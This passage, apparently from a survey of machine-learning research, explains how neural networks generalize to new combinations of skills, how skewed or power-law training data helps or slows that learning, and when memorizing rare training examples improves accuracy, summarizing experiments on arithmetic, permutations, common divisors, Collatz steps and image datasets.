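The pairs (60, 50) and (6, 7) give the same answer when the third number is 20. If the learner treats them as interchangeable, it can answer 60 + 50 + 40 from 6 + 7 + 40, which is 53. The pairs (6, 7) and (1, 12) give the same answer when the third number is 5, so the learner can also answer 60 + 50 + 90 in two substitutions. The first gives 6 + 7 + 90, which it has not seen either, and the second gives 1 + 12 + 90. It cannot answer any sum whose third number is 70.

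Two fragments of an input are functionally k-equivalent if they occur in at least k shared contexts in the training data and give the same result in all of them. The substitution graph has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by k-equivalent fragments. An input is in the k-coverage if some path connects it to a training example. The table shows 1-coverage. A learner that requires two shared contexts could not answer any new sum in the table, since no two pairs share more than one context.

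Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization within this coverage. A network with the clock circuit could also answer the sums ending in 70, because addition has structure that substitution can't exploit. For example, order doesn't matter, and both steps use the same operation. To remove this extra structure, the researchers trained transformers on random functions whose only pattern was the two-step form.

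With 50 symbols, there were about 61,000 combinations of familiar steps. A training set of 5,000 examples brought all of them within 1-coverage, but the networks needed around 20,000 to answer nearly all of them correctly. With 10,000, accuracy rose faster on combinations with more shared contexts, and combinations with few still lagged behind after very long training. Accuracy never rose above chance on inputs outside the coverage. The researchers sampled uniformly, but they note that rare combinations in skewed data would have few shared contexts and could be too hard to learn in practice.

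They also proved how much data a two-step task with n symbols requires. Apart from logarithmic factors, a learner that needs k shared contexts requires about

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

examples. A rough argument gives the same exponent. If the training set contains a share p of the n³ inputs, two equivalent pairs both appear in a given context with probability p², so they share np² contexts on average. When that number is small, the chance of sharing at least k is roughly (np²)^k. About n pairs lead to each intermediate result, and each needs a link to at least one of the others, so n(np²)^k has to be around 1. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

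The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. Chang and colleagues measured 2.26 for their main transformer, close to the 2.25 predicted for k = 2. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by about 4.8 and the number of possible inputs by 8, so the share of combinations needed falls. Networks with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters had similar exponents, between 2.13 and 2.28, so making the network larger did not substitute for more data.

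Substitution works badly when two steps use the same part of the input. For example, (60, 50) and (6, 7) both make 13, but they are no longer interchangeable if the second step also uses the second number. Transformers trained on random functions of this kind did not fully generalize in the usual training time, even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data, one reached 96%, but it had formed separate representations of the same intermediate result for different second inputs. Training networks to write out the intermediate result reduced the data needed, lowering the exponent for three-step tasks from 2.58 to 1.76, but did not fully solve this problem.

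### Slow inferences and undetermined ones

A network may fail on a new combination because it needs more training or because its training data do not determine the answer. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, separates these cases mathematically for networks that represent each entity as a position and each relation as a movement. For the fact that relation r leads from a to b, the error is

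x_a + r − x_b

where x_a and x_b are the positions of a and b. On a street map, the relations might be "one block north", "one block east" and "diagonally across". The network should learn that the diagonal movement equals the other two added together. It can do so if the training facts include a diagonal between two places that a known route north and then east also connects. If all the diagonals in training connect other places, the network can fit every fact perfectly and still have the wrong diagonal for the route.

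All the training facts together constrain some combinations of positions and movements strongly, some weakly and some not at all. In the simplest network, the remaining error in a law such as "north plus east equals diagonal" after training time t is

error(t) = Σ a_k · e_k · exp(−λ_k t / τ)

Here e_k is the initial error in combination k, a_k is how much the law depends on that combination, and τ sets the time scale. The strength λ_k is how firmly the facts constrain the combination. Doubling λ_k halves the time needed to reduce the error from that combination. If a law depends on a combination with zero strength, the error from that combination never shrinks.

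Repeating a fact can therefore speed up the learning of combinations that the facts already constrain, but only a different fact can constrain a new one. In deeper networks, the unconstrained combinations may change during training, but the facts still do not determine their final values.

Rydel tested the theory on 200 artificial worlds for each of three network depths. In worlds with 16 laws that differed in their supporting facts, the median time to learn a law in the simplest networks ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data. The theory predicted these times almost exactly from the initial weights and the training facts.

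In another experiment, the training facts did not determine a law until Rydel added a single linking fact. After 2,000 more passes, the simplest networks answered 77.4% of the untrained questions about that law correctly, and the deeper ones answered all of them correctly. Without that fact, accuracy stayed at 10.9% or below.

A single fact could also join two separately learned maps. Before the linking fact was added, networks correctly answered at most about one of 80 questions that spanned the maps. After 30,000 more passes, they answered nearly all of them. In 468 of the 600 cases, the network lost at least one original fact while moving one map into line with the other, and all but one of these networks recovered. The theory covers only linear networks and relations that add together, so it does not establish that transformers learn two-step facts in the same way.

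## Why skewed sampling can help networks combine skills

Skewed training data hurt performance on SCAN, but it can help a network combine even its rarest skills when training examples are drawn from all possible combinations. In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang and colleagues found this on four tasks, all tested on uniformly sampled problems.

In the arithmetic task, networks with 600 million parameters had to evaluate expressions such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 without writing out steps. The numbers ran from 1 to 50, and in the skewed version their frequencies followed the Zipf formula with α = 1. The researchers ranked the numbers in random order, so a number's frequency did not depend on its size. After about 10 million expressions, accuracy averaged about 82% with skewed training and 64% with uniform training.

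In the task described earlier, the skills were the 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, and each problem combined four of them. Training with α = 1.5 succeeded where uniform training failed, although it gave networks hardly any practice at combining rare permutations with one another. The 24 rarest permutations made up 0.9% of the tokens. Of the roughly 51 million problems in a training run, on average only 0.3 would consist entirely of those 24, compared with 82,000 under uniform sampling.

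The other two tasks used ordinary words. In one, small transformers learned invented facts about 20 or 50 people and answered questions that chained three or four relations. A shorter example, with two relations, is "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Bob?" The skew applied to the 20 relations. In the other task, transformers learned school-style maths problems with up to eight operations, and the skew applied to the numbers. Both tasks used α = 1. Accuracy rose earlier with skewed training for both group sizes, both chain lengths, and both ordinary and modular arithmetic.

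### Multiplying hidden signs

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues analysed a much simpler task. Each of d skills has a hidden sign, +1 or −1. A problem lists k skills, drawn independently, and the answer is the product of their signs. For example, if the four skills in a problem have the signs −, +, − and −, the answer is −1. The learner sees the skills' names and the answer, and has to work out the signs.

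It keeps an adjustable number w_i for each skill and answers with the product of the numbers for the skills in the problem. Training reduces half the squared difference between this product and the right answer. If skill i has frequency p_i and true sign s_i, the expected loss depends on two averages:

A = Σ p_i w_i s_i

B = Σ p_i w_i²

A is the frequency-weighted match between the learner's numbers and the true signs. It is 1 when every number is correct and close to 0 when right and wrong guesses cancel out. B measures how large the numbers are. Because the skills in a problem are independent, the average of a product of k terms is the average term raised to the power k, so the expected loss is

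½(B^k − 2A^k + 1)

A training step of size η changes the number for skill j by

η · k · p_j · (A^(k−1) · s_j − B^(k−1) · w_j)

The first term in the brackets moves the number towards the true sign, and the second shrinks it towards zero. The learning signal for skill j is therefore proportional to p_j · A^(k−1), so it depends on how often the skill occurs and how much the learner knows about the other k − 1 skills in the problem. Someone who knows three of the four signs can work out the last from the answer, but someone who knows none learns almost nothing about any particular skill.

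At the start, the numbers are random, with a typical size of r. Under uniform sampling, about half of them have the right sign, and with many skills the right and wrong ones nearly cancel out. Under skewed sampling, a few common skills dominate the average, so less of it cancels. The typical size of A is r · √(Σ p_i²). With 10,000 skills, this is 0.01r under uniform sampling and 0.42r at α = 1.5. For problems with four skills, the early signals are:

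| Skill | Frequency p_j | Typical A, in units of r | Signal p_j · A³, in units of r³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any skill, uniform | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| Commonest, α = 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.029 |
| Rarest, α = 1.5 | 0.00000039 | 0.42 | 0.000000029 |

Under skewed sampling, the rarest skill occurs about 260 times less often than under uniform sampling. But A³ is about 76,000 times larger, so the initial signal for even this skill is about 290 times stronger.

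The shrinking term makes uniform training even harder. If r is 0.1, this term is about 100 times as strong as the learning signal under uniform sampling, so the numbers drift towards zero, where there is no learning signal. At α = 1.5, the learning signal is instead several hundred times as strong as the shrinking term.

A can also start out negative if the learner's first guesses about the common skills are mostly wrong. Training then drives all the numbers towards the opposite of the true signs. This is harmless when k is even, because reversing an even number of signs doesn't change their product.

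### From common skills to rare ones

Learning has three stages in this analysis. First, the strong signal for the common skills moves the learner away from its uninformative starting point. Learning the common skills then increases A, which strengthens the signal for every other skill. In the example with 10,000 skills, the ten most common make up 77% of the tokens at α = 1.5, so A is about 0.77 once the learner knows them. If r was 0.1, A³ has grown from about 0.000076 to 0.46, and a problem containing a rare skill now gives a signal about 6,000 times stronger than at the start.

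Skew becomes a disadvantage in the last stage, because the learner can now make good use of a rare skill but seldom encounters one. The rarest of the 10,000 skills occurs in about one problem in 650,000, compared with one in 2,500 under uniform sampling.

To check this account, Wang and colleagues sorted the permutations into five groups by frequency. They then measured the gradient on problems that contained one permutation from the rarest group. The gradient indicates how strongly a set of problems would change the network's weights. Once the network had begun to learn the common permutations, the gradient was much larger when the other three permutations came from the most common group than when they came from the middle groups. Later, the loss fell much more slowly on problems made up of rare permutations than on problems made up of common ones.

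This may explain why α = 1.5 helped here but led to memorization in the task with the ring of images, where remembering a few common images was enough to answer most of the training set. The most common permutation makes up 41% of the tokens, but the most common problem, which uses it four times, makes up only 2.9% of the training set. Remembering whole problems therefore helps much less, while knowing the common permutations helps the network learn from nearly every problem.

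### How much skew, and in what order

More skew strengthens the early signal by increasing A, but it also makes the rarest skill rarer. In the example with 10,000 skills and k = 4, these effects combine as follows:

| α | Typical A, in units of r | Rarest skill's frequency relative to uniform | Its early signal relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 230 |
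| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.0039 | 290 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.00006 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.000000008 | 0.005 |

The permutation experiments showed a similar trade-off. Networks failed with α = 0.5 and 0.75 but learned with 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Those with α = 1.5 learned fastest at first but had fallen behind by the end because they took so long to learn the rare permutations.

These runs ranked the permutations in dictionary order, from 12345 to 54321, which gives the network some extra help. The first 24 permutations all leave the first object in place, and so does any combination of them. The most common skills therefore make up a smaller version of the task, with only 24 possible answers. With α = 1, networks learned when the permutations were in dictionary order but not in random order. With α = 1.5, they also learned in random and reversed order, so strong skew helps even when the common skills are not especially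 easy.

Individual skills also had to differ in frequency. In another experiment, the researchers divided the permutations into groups whose total frequencies followed the Zipf formula with α = 1.5, but kept permutations within each group equally frequent. Networks learned faster with more groups, and with 20 or fewer the loss barely moved in 200,000 updates. The formula for A suggests a reason, because A's typical size grows with the number of groups. It is 0.09r for 120 equally frequent skills, 0.13r with five groups, 0.21r with 20, 0.33r with 60 and 0.45r when every skill has its own frequency. But A cannot fully explain the results, because networks learned from the ordinary Zipf distribution with α = 1, which gives only 0.24r, while those trained with 60 groups were still far from learning the task.

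Uniform training also worked when the researchers added shorter problems, with one, two or three permutations. Progress stalled several times, but skewed sampling greatly shortened the stalls. The simple task shows why short problems help. When k is 1, the factor A^(k−1) equals 1, so the learner gets a full signal about a skill without knowing any others. So skew is one of at least two ways to get a network started on a task that combines several unknown parts.

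### What the theory guarantees

Wang and colleagues proved two results about the number of examples needed to learn the hidden signs. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the desired accuracy, they are:

uniform sampling: at least about d^(k/2)

skewed sampling: at most about d^(2α)

The uniform result covers a broad class of methods that learn from average correlations between inputs and answers, including gradient descent on fresh examples with squared error. It assumes the learner does not make an enormous number of measurements of these correlations. The skewed result covers only the learner described above, which already knows the answer is a product with one factor per skill. It also requires that α is above 1, that k is even and stays fixed as the number of skills grows, and that the initial numbers are suitably small.

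The number of examples guaranteed to be enough under skewed sampling is below the lower bound for uniform sampling only if k, the number of skills per problem, is greater than 4α. With 10,000 skills and α = 1.5, about 10¹² examples are enough under skewed sampling. Uniform sampling needs at least about 10¹⁶ if each problem has eight skills, so skew has a clear advantage there. With four skills per problem, the lower bound for uniform sampling is only about 10⁸, so the two results do not prove that skew has any advantage, even though it makes the early signal for the rarest skill 290 times stronger.

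The permutation experiment used α = 1.5 with four skills per problem, but the proof would need at least about six. The other three tasks used α = 1, which the proof excludes. All four experiments are therefore evidence that skew can help outside the range where the proof guarantees it.

Uniformly sampled examples contain enough information to learn from, so the limit on uniform sampling comes from the learning method. Each example gives an equation for whether an even or odd number of its skills have a negative sign. With 10,000 skills and k = 4, tens of thousands of uniform examples would usually be enough to find the signs with ordinary algebra, except that reversing all of them would fit the equations equally well.

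### Common divisors

Skew has also helped networks learn to find the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million and counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 they could recognize. With uniformly sampled pairs written in base 10, a network recognized 13 divisors, including 2, 5 and 20, which it could detect from the last digits. When the correct answer was not one of these 13, the network gave the largest of them that divided both numbers, so it answered 5 instead of 15. It still got 84.7% of random pairs right, because about 61% of them have a greatest common divisor of 1.

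Charton then sampled the numbers so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones, which makes the frequency of a number n roughly proportional to 1/n. The base-10 score rose from 13 to 48. The most common numbers were also the smallest, so the network saw many easy problems, unlike in the arithmetic task, where the numbers were shuffled. Charton compares this to children memorizing small sums before attempting larger ones.

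By contrast, networks scored higher when the answers were less skewed. Among random pairs, the frequency of a divisor k is proportional to 1/k^α, with α = 2. Reducing α to 1, while keeping small numbers common, raised the base-10 score from 48 to 65, and networks using large bases reached 91. With α = 0.5, the best score was 92.

When all answers were equally common, a network trained on uniformly sampled numbers in base 10 gave unstable answers. At one point, it answered 1 for pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1, 3, 7 or 9. After another 300,000 examples it answered 11 or 19 for the same pairs, and after 300,000 more it answered 73. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%. The network could not yet tell these pairs apart. Its best guess for the whole group under skewed training was the most common answer, which was also the smallest. When the answers were equally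 common, no guess was better than the others, so small changes in the weights could switch the network from one answer to another.

After long training on uniformly distributed answers with large bases, some networks recognized 95 to 99 of the 100 divisors, more than any did with a skewed distribution. One that recognized 95 scored lowest on divisors 1, 2 and 3, at 43%, 74% and 85%. These are by far the most common answers for random pairs, so a network can recognize more divisors and still do worse on ordinary problems.

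### Collatz steps

A later study, *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), did not find the same benefit from changing the distribution. Charton and Narayanan trained transformers on a calculation from the Collatz problem, a puzzle in number theory. The calculation starts with an odd number n and repeatedly replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until the result is odd. From 7, the first rule gives 11, 17 and 26, and halving gives 13, so this calculation has three steps up and one down.

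Half of all odd numbers need one step up, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on. The number of steps down follows the same pattern. Networks learned one combination of step counts at a time, beginning with one up and one down, which accounts for 25% of odd numbers. They mostly did the arithmetic correctly on combinations they had not learned, but with too few steps.

The combinations that networks failed on were rare, so the researchers tried making them more common in training. They used numbers for which every count from 1 to 16 steps up was equally likely, or for which the probability of a count was inversely proportional to the count. They still tested the networks on the natural distribution. Networks that wrote numbers in an even base mostly did about as well as before or somewhat worse, though accuracy in base 54 improved from 90.3% to 97.3% with the inverse distribution.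 In odd bases, accuracy collapsed. In base 9, for example, it fell from 82.8% to 0.1% with uniform counts and 0.3% with the inverse distribution.

A mismatch between training and test data cannot explain a score that low, because a network that had learned only the simplest combination would get 25%. Charton and Narayanan suggest that networks using odd bases need the natural, skewed distribution to learn the task at all. The simplest combination made up only 3% of the training data with uniform counts and 15% with the inverse distribution, so networks had fewer chances to learn the case they normally master first. That would fit the idea that common cases get learning started, but the experiment did not test it.

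Difficulty, as well as frequency, can affect which cases a network learns first. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) trained a transformer on arithmetic with ten equally common levels of difficulty, and the transformer mastered the three easiest levels long before the others.

### Repeating a random subset

Skew can help even when it applies to arbitrary examples and makes no skill more common than another. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, first compared training sets of different sizes while keeping the total number of presentations fixed. With about a billion presentations, networks trained on 25 million different examples, each repeated about 42 times, recognized 62 common divisors on average, while networks for which nearly every example was new recognized 27. Too much repetition did harm, and networks trained on only a million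 different examples stopped improving at 21.

The difference was greater for multiplication modulo 67, with numbers up to a million. After 600 million presentations, none of the 30 networks trained on fresh examples had learned the task. Seven of the 25 networks trained on 50 million examples, each repeated 12 times, had learned it almost perfectly. No network trained on 10 million or fewer examples had.

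The researchers then presented some randomly chosen examples much more often than the rest. When 50,000 of 100 million common-divisor examples appeared 3,000 times each, the number of divisors that networks recognized rose from 37 to 69. Those 50,000 examples made up a quarter of the training, and each of the others appeared only four or five times. In multiplication, networks reached 92% accuracy when 25 million examples appeared 18 times each and another 150 million appeared once.

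Choosing the repeated examples deliberately worked no better than choosing them at random, and replacing them during training didn't help either. But repeated and new examples had to appear in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update. The randomly chosen examples had the same mix of numbers and answers as the rest, so the account based on common skills doesn't explain the benefit. Charton and Kempe leave the explanation as an open problem, but they do show that repeating part of the training set, which gives a network more opportunity to memorize it, can improve generalization.

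### The cost of rare rules

In other tasks, skew mainly slows learning down. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial data structured like a simple grammar. A category label produces a short string of symbols, each symbol produces another string at the next level, and so on for L levels. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol can be rewritten by any of m rules. The network receives only the bottom level and has to predict the category.

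If all the rules are equally common, the network needs about v · m^L examples, and its error then falls quickly. The researchers made the rules at one level follow the Zipf formula. When this is the bottom level, a rule with frequency f needs about

v · m^(L−1) / f

examples. With 25 symbols, 25 rules for each and two levels, uniform rules require about 16,000 examples. At α = 2, the most common rules require only about 1,000, but the rarest require about 630,000.

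The error therefore falls gradually as the network learns rarer and rarer rules. With P training examples, it eventually shrinks in proportion to

P^(−(α−1)/α)

Halving the error takes four times as many examples at α = 2 and eight times as many at α = 1.5 when the test has the same skew as the training data. A uniform test would give the rare rules more weight, so halving the error would take even more examples.

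In this theory, a network learns a bottom-level rule once the rule's own correlation with the category stands out from random variation, and image-style networks closely followed the predicted learning curves. Knowing the common rules does not strengthen a rare rule's correlation with the category, whereas with the hidden signs, each common sign the learner knows makes the problems with rare skills more informative.

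Cagnetta and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the last symbol of each string instead of its category. Rare rules again needed more examples, but in the long run the skew did not change how fast the loss approached its final value. That speed depended on the levels of the grammar, because networks with more data could detect relationships between more distant symbols.

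## When memorizing rare cases pays

A learner can pick up a rare rule if it sees enough examples of it. But some rare cases follow no rule the learner could find, and many of them appear only once in training, so the learner must either store them or get them wrong. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner has to memorize such cases to get the best possible accuracy on new examples.

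### What a single example is worth

Feldman treats each category as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species close up, among leaves or in flight. The learner cannot reliably classify examples from a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

Suppose the training set has n examples. A subpopulation with frequency 1/n appears about once in training and about once in the next n cases, so memorizing the label of its only example improves accuracy by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. The learner cannot distinguish these two kinds of subpopulation, because each has appeared exactly once in training.

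In one of Feldman's examples, half the data comes from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from subpopulations with frequency 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. If n is 50,000, each subpopulation of the first kind accounts for one in 50,000 cases, and each of the second kind for one in 2.5 billion. About 68% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. About 27% of these single examples come from the more common subpopulations and are useful to memorize, but the learner can't tell which they are, so it has to memorize the rest too.

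In simplified form, Feldman's bound is

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

τ = average of p²(1 − p)^(n−1) / average of p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The averages are over the possible frequencies p of a subpopulation. τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. The best possible error is the lowest that a learner can achieve with the same training set and without knowing which subpopulations are common.

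Suppose a learner sees n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent α = 1. About 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation, and the expected frequency of such a subpopulation, τ, is 0.47/n. With ten equally common categories, the best learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that guesses on subpopulations it saw only once has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

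In the next table, the training set stays at 50,000 examples while the mixture of subpopulations varies. The last column gives the share of new cases that come from subpopulations seen exactly once in training. A learner that ignores those single examples can lose at most that much accuracy.

| Subpopulations | Frequencies | Singletons in training | New cases from subpopulations seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
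| 1,000 | uniform | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | α = 1 | 0% | 0.02% |
| 50,000 | uniform | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | α = 1 | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 million | uniform | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 million | α = 1 | 42.5% | 6.2% |

In a uniform mixture, all subpopulations have the same frequency. Memorizing singletons can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether that frequency is close to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. In a Zipf mixture, the frequencies vary widely, and once there are at least n subpopulations, some always have a frequency near 1/n. So memorization can help without a long tail, but a long tail makes the need for it hard to avoid.

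The argument assumes that a singleton's label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. A learner that knows column subtraction, for example, can work out 226 − 68 without remembering it. The argument also assumes that learning one member's label changes the learner's answers for the rest of its subpopulation, as it would in an exemplar model.

Even when some labels are wrong, memorizing a singleton, the only training example from its subpopulation, improves expected accuracy if its label is more likely to be right than any other. The accuracy lost by ignoring it is proportional to the gap between the probability that the given label is right and the probability of the next most likely label. If those probabilities are 80% and 10%, the loss is 0.7 times what it would be if labels were always right. When a wrong label occurs in a common subpopulation, the learner can infer the right one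 from the other examples, and memorizing the error can reduce accuracy.

Memorizing singletons doesn't help with subpopulations that never appeared in the training data. As in Baayen's measure of productivity, the share of training examples that are singletons estimates the share of new cases that will come from such unseen subpopulations. In Feldman's example, this is 17%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this estimate to derive a lower bound on a language model's errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, which a model might get right without having seen them because they follow from rules.

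### Training with and without an image

Feldman's theory concerns an idealized learner. To test it on real networks, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much each training image mattered. The memorization score of image i is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The score is 1 if the network always gets the image right after training on it and never otherwise. The influence of image i on a test image j is how much more often the network gets j right when trained with i than without it.

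Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and gave each network a random 70% of the images. About 1,400 networks therefore trained on any given image and about 600 did not, so the same 2,000 networks could be used to estimate the effect of leaving out each image.

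About 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images contributed more to accuracy than random ones did, but most of the loss came from having about a third less data.

The influence estimates are stronger evidence. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same category by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4% and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The 888 images accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

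Some of these pairs are artefacts of how people collected the photographs. Influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

### Suppressing memorization

Later work shows that the value of memorizing depends on how much data a network has. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a random number as well as its category, and added an output to predict the number from the network's internal activity. No rule connects the images with the numbers, so correct predictions show that the activity still identifies individual images. By the end of ordinary training on ImageNet, about 70% of the predictions were correct.

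The researchers then penalized networks for making the numbers predictable. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, to 68.5%, but fell on CIFAR-100. The penalty stopped helping when the researchers trained networks on smaller parts of ImageNet, even though networks memorized more of those. When they added wrong labels, the penalty helped substantially. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, penalized networks could no longer classify the categories with few images.

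Becker and colleagues suggest that the features members of a category share are a good guide when there are plenty of examples. With only a few, the shared features may be accidental, and resemblance to one remembered image is a better guide. This supports Feldman's account of the tail but conflicts with the idea that networks always memorize exactly as much as accuracy requires. Penalizing the last layer moved memorization into earlier layers, and penalizing all the layers removed the gain on ImageNet, so that gain does not show that networks can do without memorization.

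Training methods that protect privacy also limit how much any single example can affect a network. In results Feldman cites, these methods reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The examples these networks get wrong tend to be unusual.

### Rare, atypical or mislabelled

In the 2020 experiments, the images with high memorization scores were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. An atypical example can belong to a common category. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) illustrates the tail with oddly written 3s from a collection in which 3s are common, and argues that atypicality matters more than frequency alone. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) supports this with a separate measure of how poorly an image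 fits the rest of its category. Nearly all of the 32 worst-fitting images had the maximum memorization score.

Diffusion models, which generate images, can store an unusual training image and hardly ever reproduce it. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes experiments that varied the number of copies of an image in the training data. A model needed about eight copies before it produced the image at least once in 100,000 attempts, whichever collection the image came from. But the more atypical the image was, the fewer copies it took for an internal measure to detect memorization, and a single copy was enough for the most atypical images.

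Unusual examples are hard to tell from mislabelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two pictures of moles, one labelled correctly and one mislabelled as melanoma. The network's uncertainty about the two changed in almost the same way during training. Its predictions were a better clue, because they usually kept disagreeing with the given label on mislabelled images but did so only some of the time on difficult ones.

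*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports a measure that responds more to memorized wrong labels than to difficult correct ones. Half of all the labels in that test were wrong, so many of the errors must have been on ordinary images, whose correct labels a network can infer from similar images. The result is compatible with Feldman's claim because that claim is about singletons, which have no similar examples in the training data.

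### Random strings

Pictures always share some features, so it is hard to separate memory from generalization. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* avoids this problem by using random binary strings. It counts a string as memorized when a network correctly predicts 90% of its digits, each from the digits before it.

Networks memorized the strings roughly in order of frequency. The number they could store grew in proportion to their size, at about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. At 1 bit per parameter, a network with a million parameters would store about 10,000 of the 100,000 strings. When α = 1, those 10,000 strings account for 81% of the training examples, so the network can do well on most examples even though it has not stored the other 90,000 strings.

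Rarer strings needed fewer presentations. In 12-layer networks, the number needed was roughly proportional to k^(−0.7), where k is the string's frequency rank. The string ranked 1,000th needed about 1/126 as many presentations as the most common one, but because it appeared 1,000 times less often, it took about eight times as long to memorize. Larger networks needed fewer presentations for a string of the same rank, and the trend continued to rarer strings.

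A network is trained on most of its rare strings late in training, when it may have become better at memorizing. To test this, the researchers replaced all the strings after 40,000 updates. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after one presentation.

After training on the new strings, the networks could no longer recall the old ones. The researchers then restored the earlier weights of the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, but kept the later attention weights, and recall of the old strings rose above chance again. So the feedforward layers seem to store the strings themselves, while the attention layers learn a reusable way to identify a string from its beginning. Skew is probably not essential for learning this method, since a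 simplified mathematical model showed the same improvement with uniform sampling.

A network can remember some examples much better than others even when it sees them all equally often. In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 9,723 medical questions and answers. They gave it the first 100 characters of each and counted how many of the following words it reproduced exactly. The longest matches came from a small share of the examples. Their analysis suggests that text is harder to memorize when many examples begin similarly but continue differently, because the beginning does not determine what comes next.

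### Exceptions and new combinations

A learner that knows only the "-ed" rule says "catched", no matter how often it hears "caught". One that stores only whole past-tense forms can say "caught" but can't form the past tense of a new verb. Models such as RULEX avoid both failures by combining a rule with stored exceptions. Rules can also operate on stored cases.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add three handwritten digits. They also put ten unfamiliar characters into the training set, each with a value from 0 to 9 and appearing only once. The test problems contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training. Strong weight decay kept some of the networks from memorizing the characters.

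| Network | Test loss without weight decay | Test loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each image separately, then adds | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Reads all three images together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Only the network that could both memorize and add did well. Once it knows the common digits, one example is enough to find the value of a new character. If the character appears with a 3 and a 5 and the total is 15, it must stand for 7. Zhou and colleagues proved a similar result for linear models, in which most rare features appear in training only alongside common ones. In modular addition, weight decay favours the rule over stored answers, but here the network needs the stored values to apply the rule.

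Memorizing exceptions can also prevent a learner from finding the right rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. A network may first learn to classify by background, because that is easier, and get the few camels on grass wrong. If the network cannot memorize individual pictures, these errors push it to learn what the animals look like, a rule that also fits the camels on grass. If it can, it memorizes those camels, and its training error falls to zero while it still classifies new pictures by background.

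### Rebalancing the data

Rebalancing gives rare cases a larger share of training, for example by repeating them or giving more weight to errors on them. This makes a network more likely to store those examples, including any wrong labels. Repeating one photograph ten times does not cover subpopulations that were missing from the data.

Collecting new examples evenly does change coverage, although not always for the better. Suppose a learner can classify every subpopulation it has seen and no others. With 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, its coverage would be as follows:

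| Training frequencies | Subpopulations covered | New cases covered if the test has α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 25% | 83% |
| Uniform | 63% | 63% |

Sampling all subpopulations equally helps this learner if they also count equally in the test and hurts it if common ones count for more. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a much milder trade-off. Seven languages, including Maori and Swahili, together made up 0.8% of the data. Raising each to 1% clearly improved results in those languages and slightly lowered results in the common ones. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), warns that giving rare cases too much weight can make a model forget common ones, and that repeated training on text from other models can make it lose the rare cases that the text was supposed to supply.

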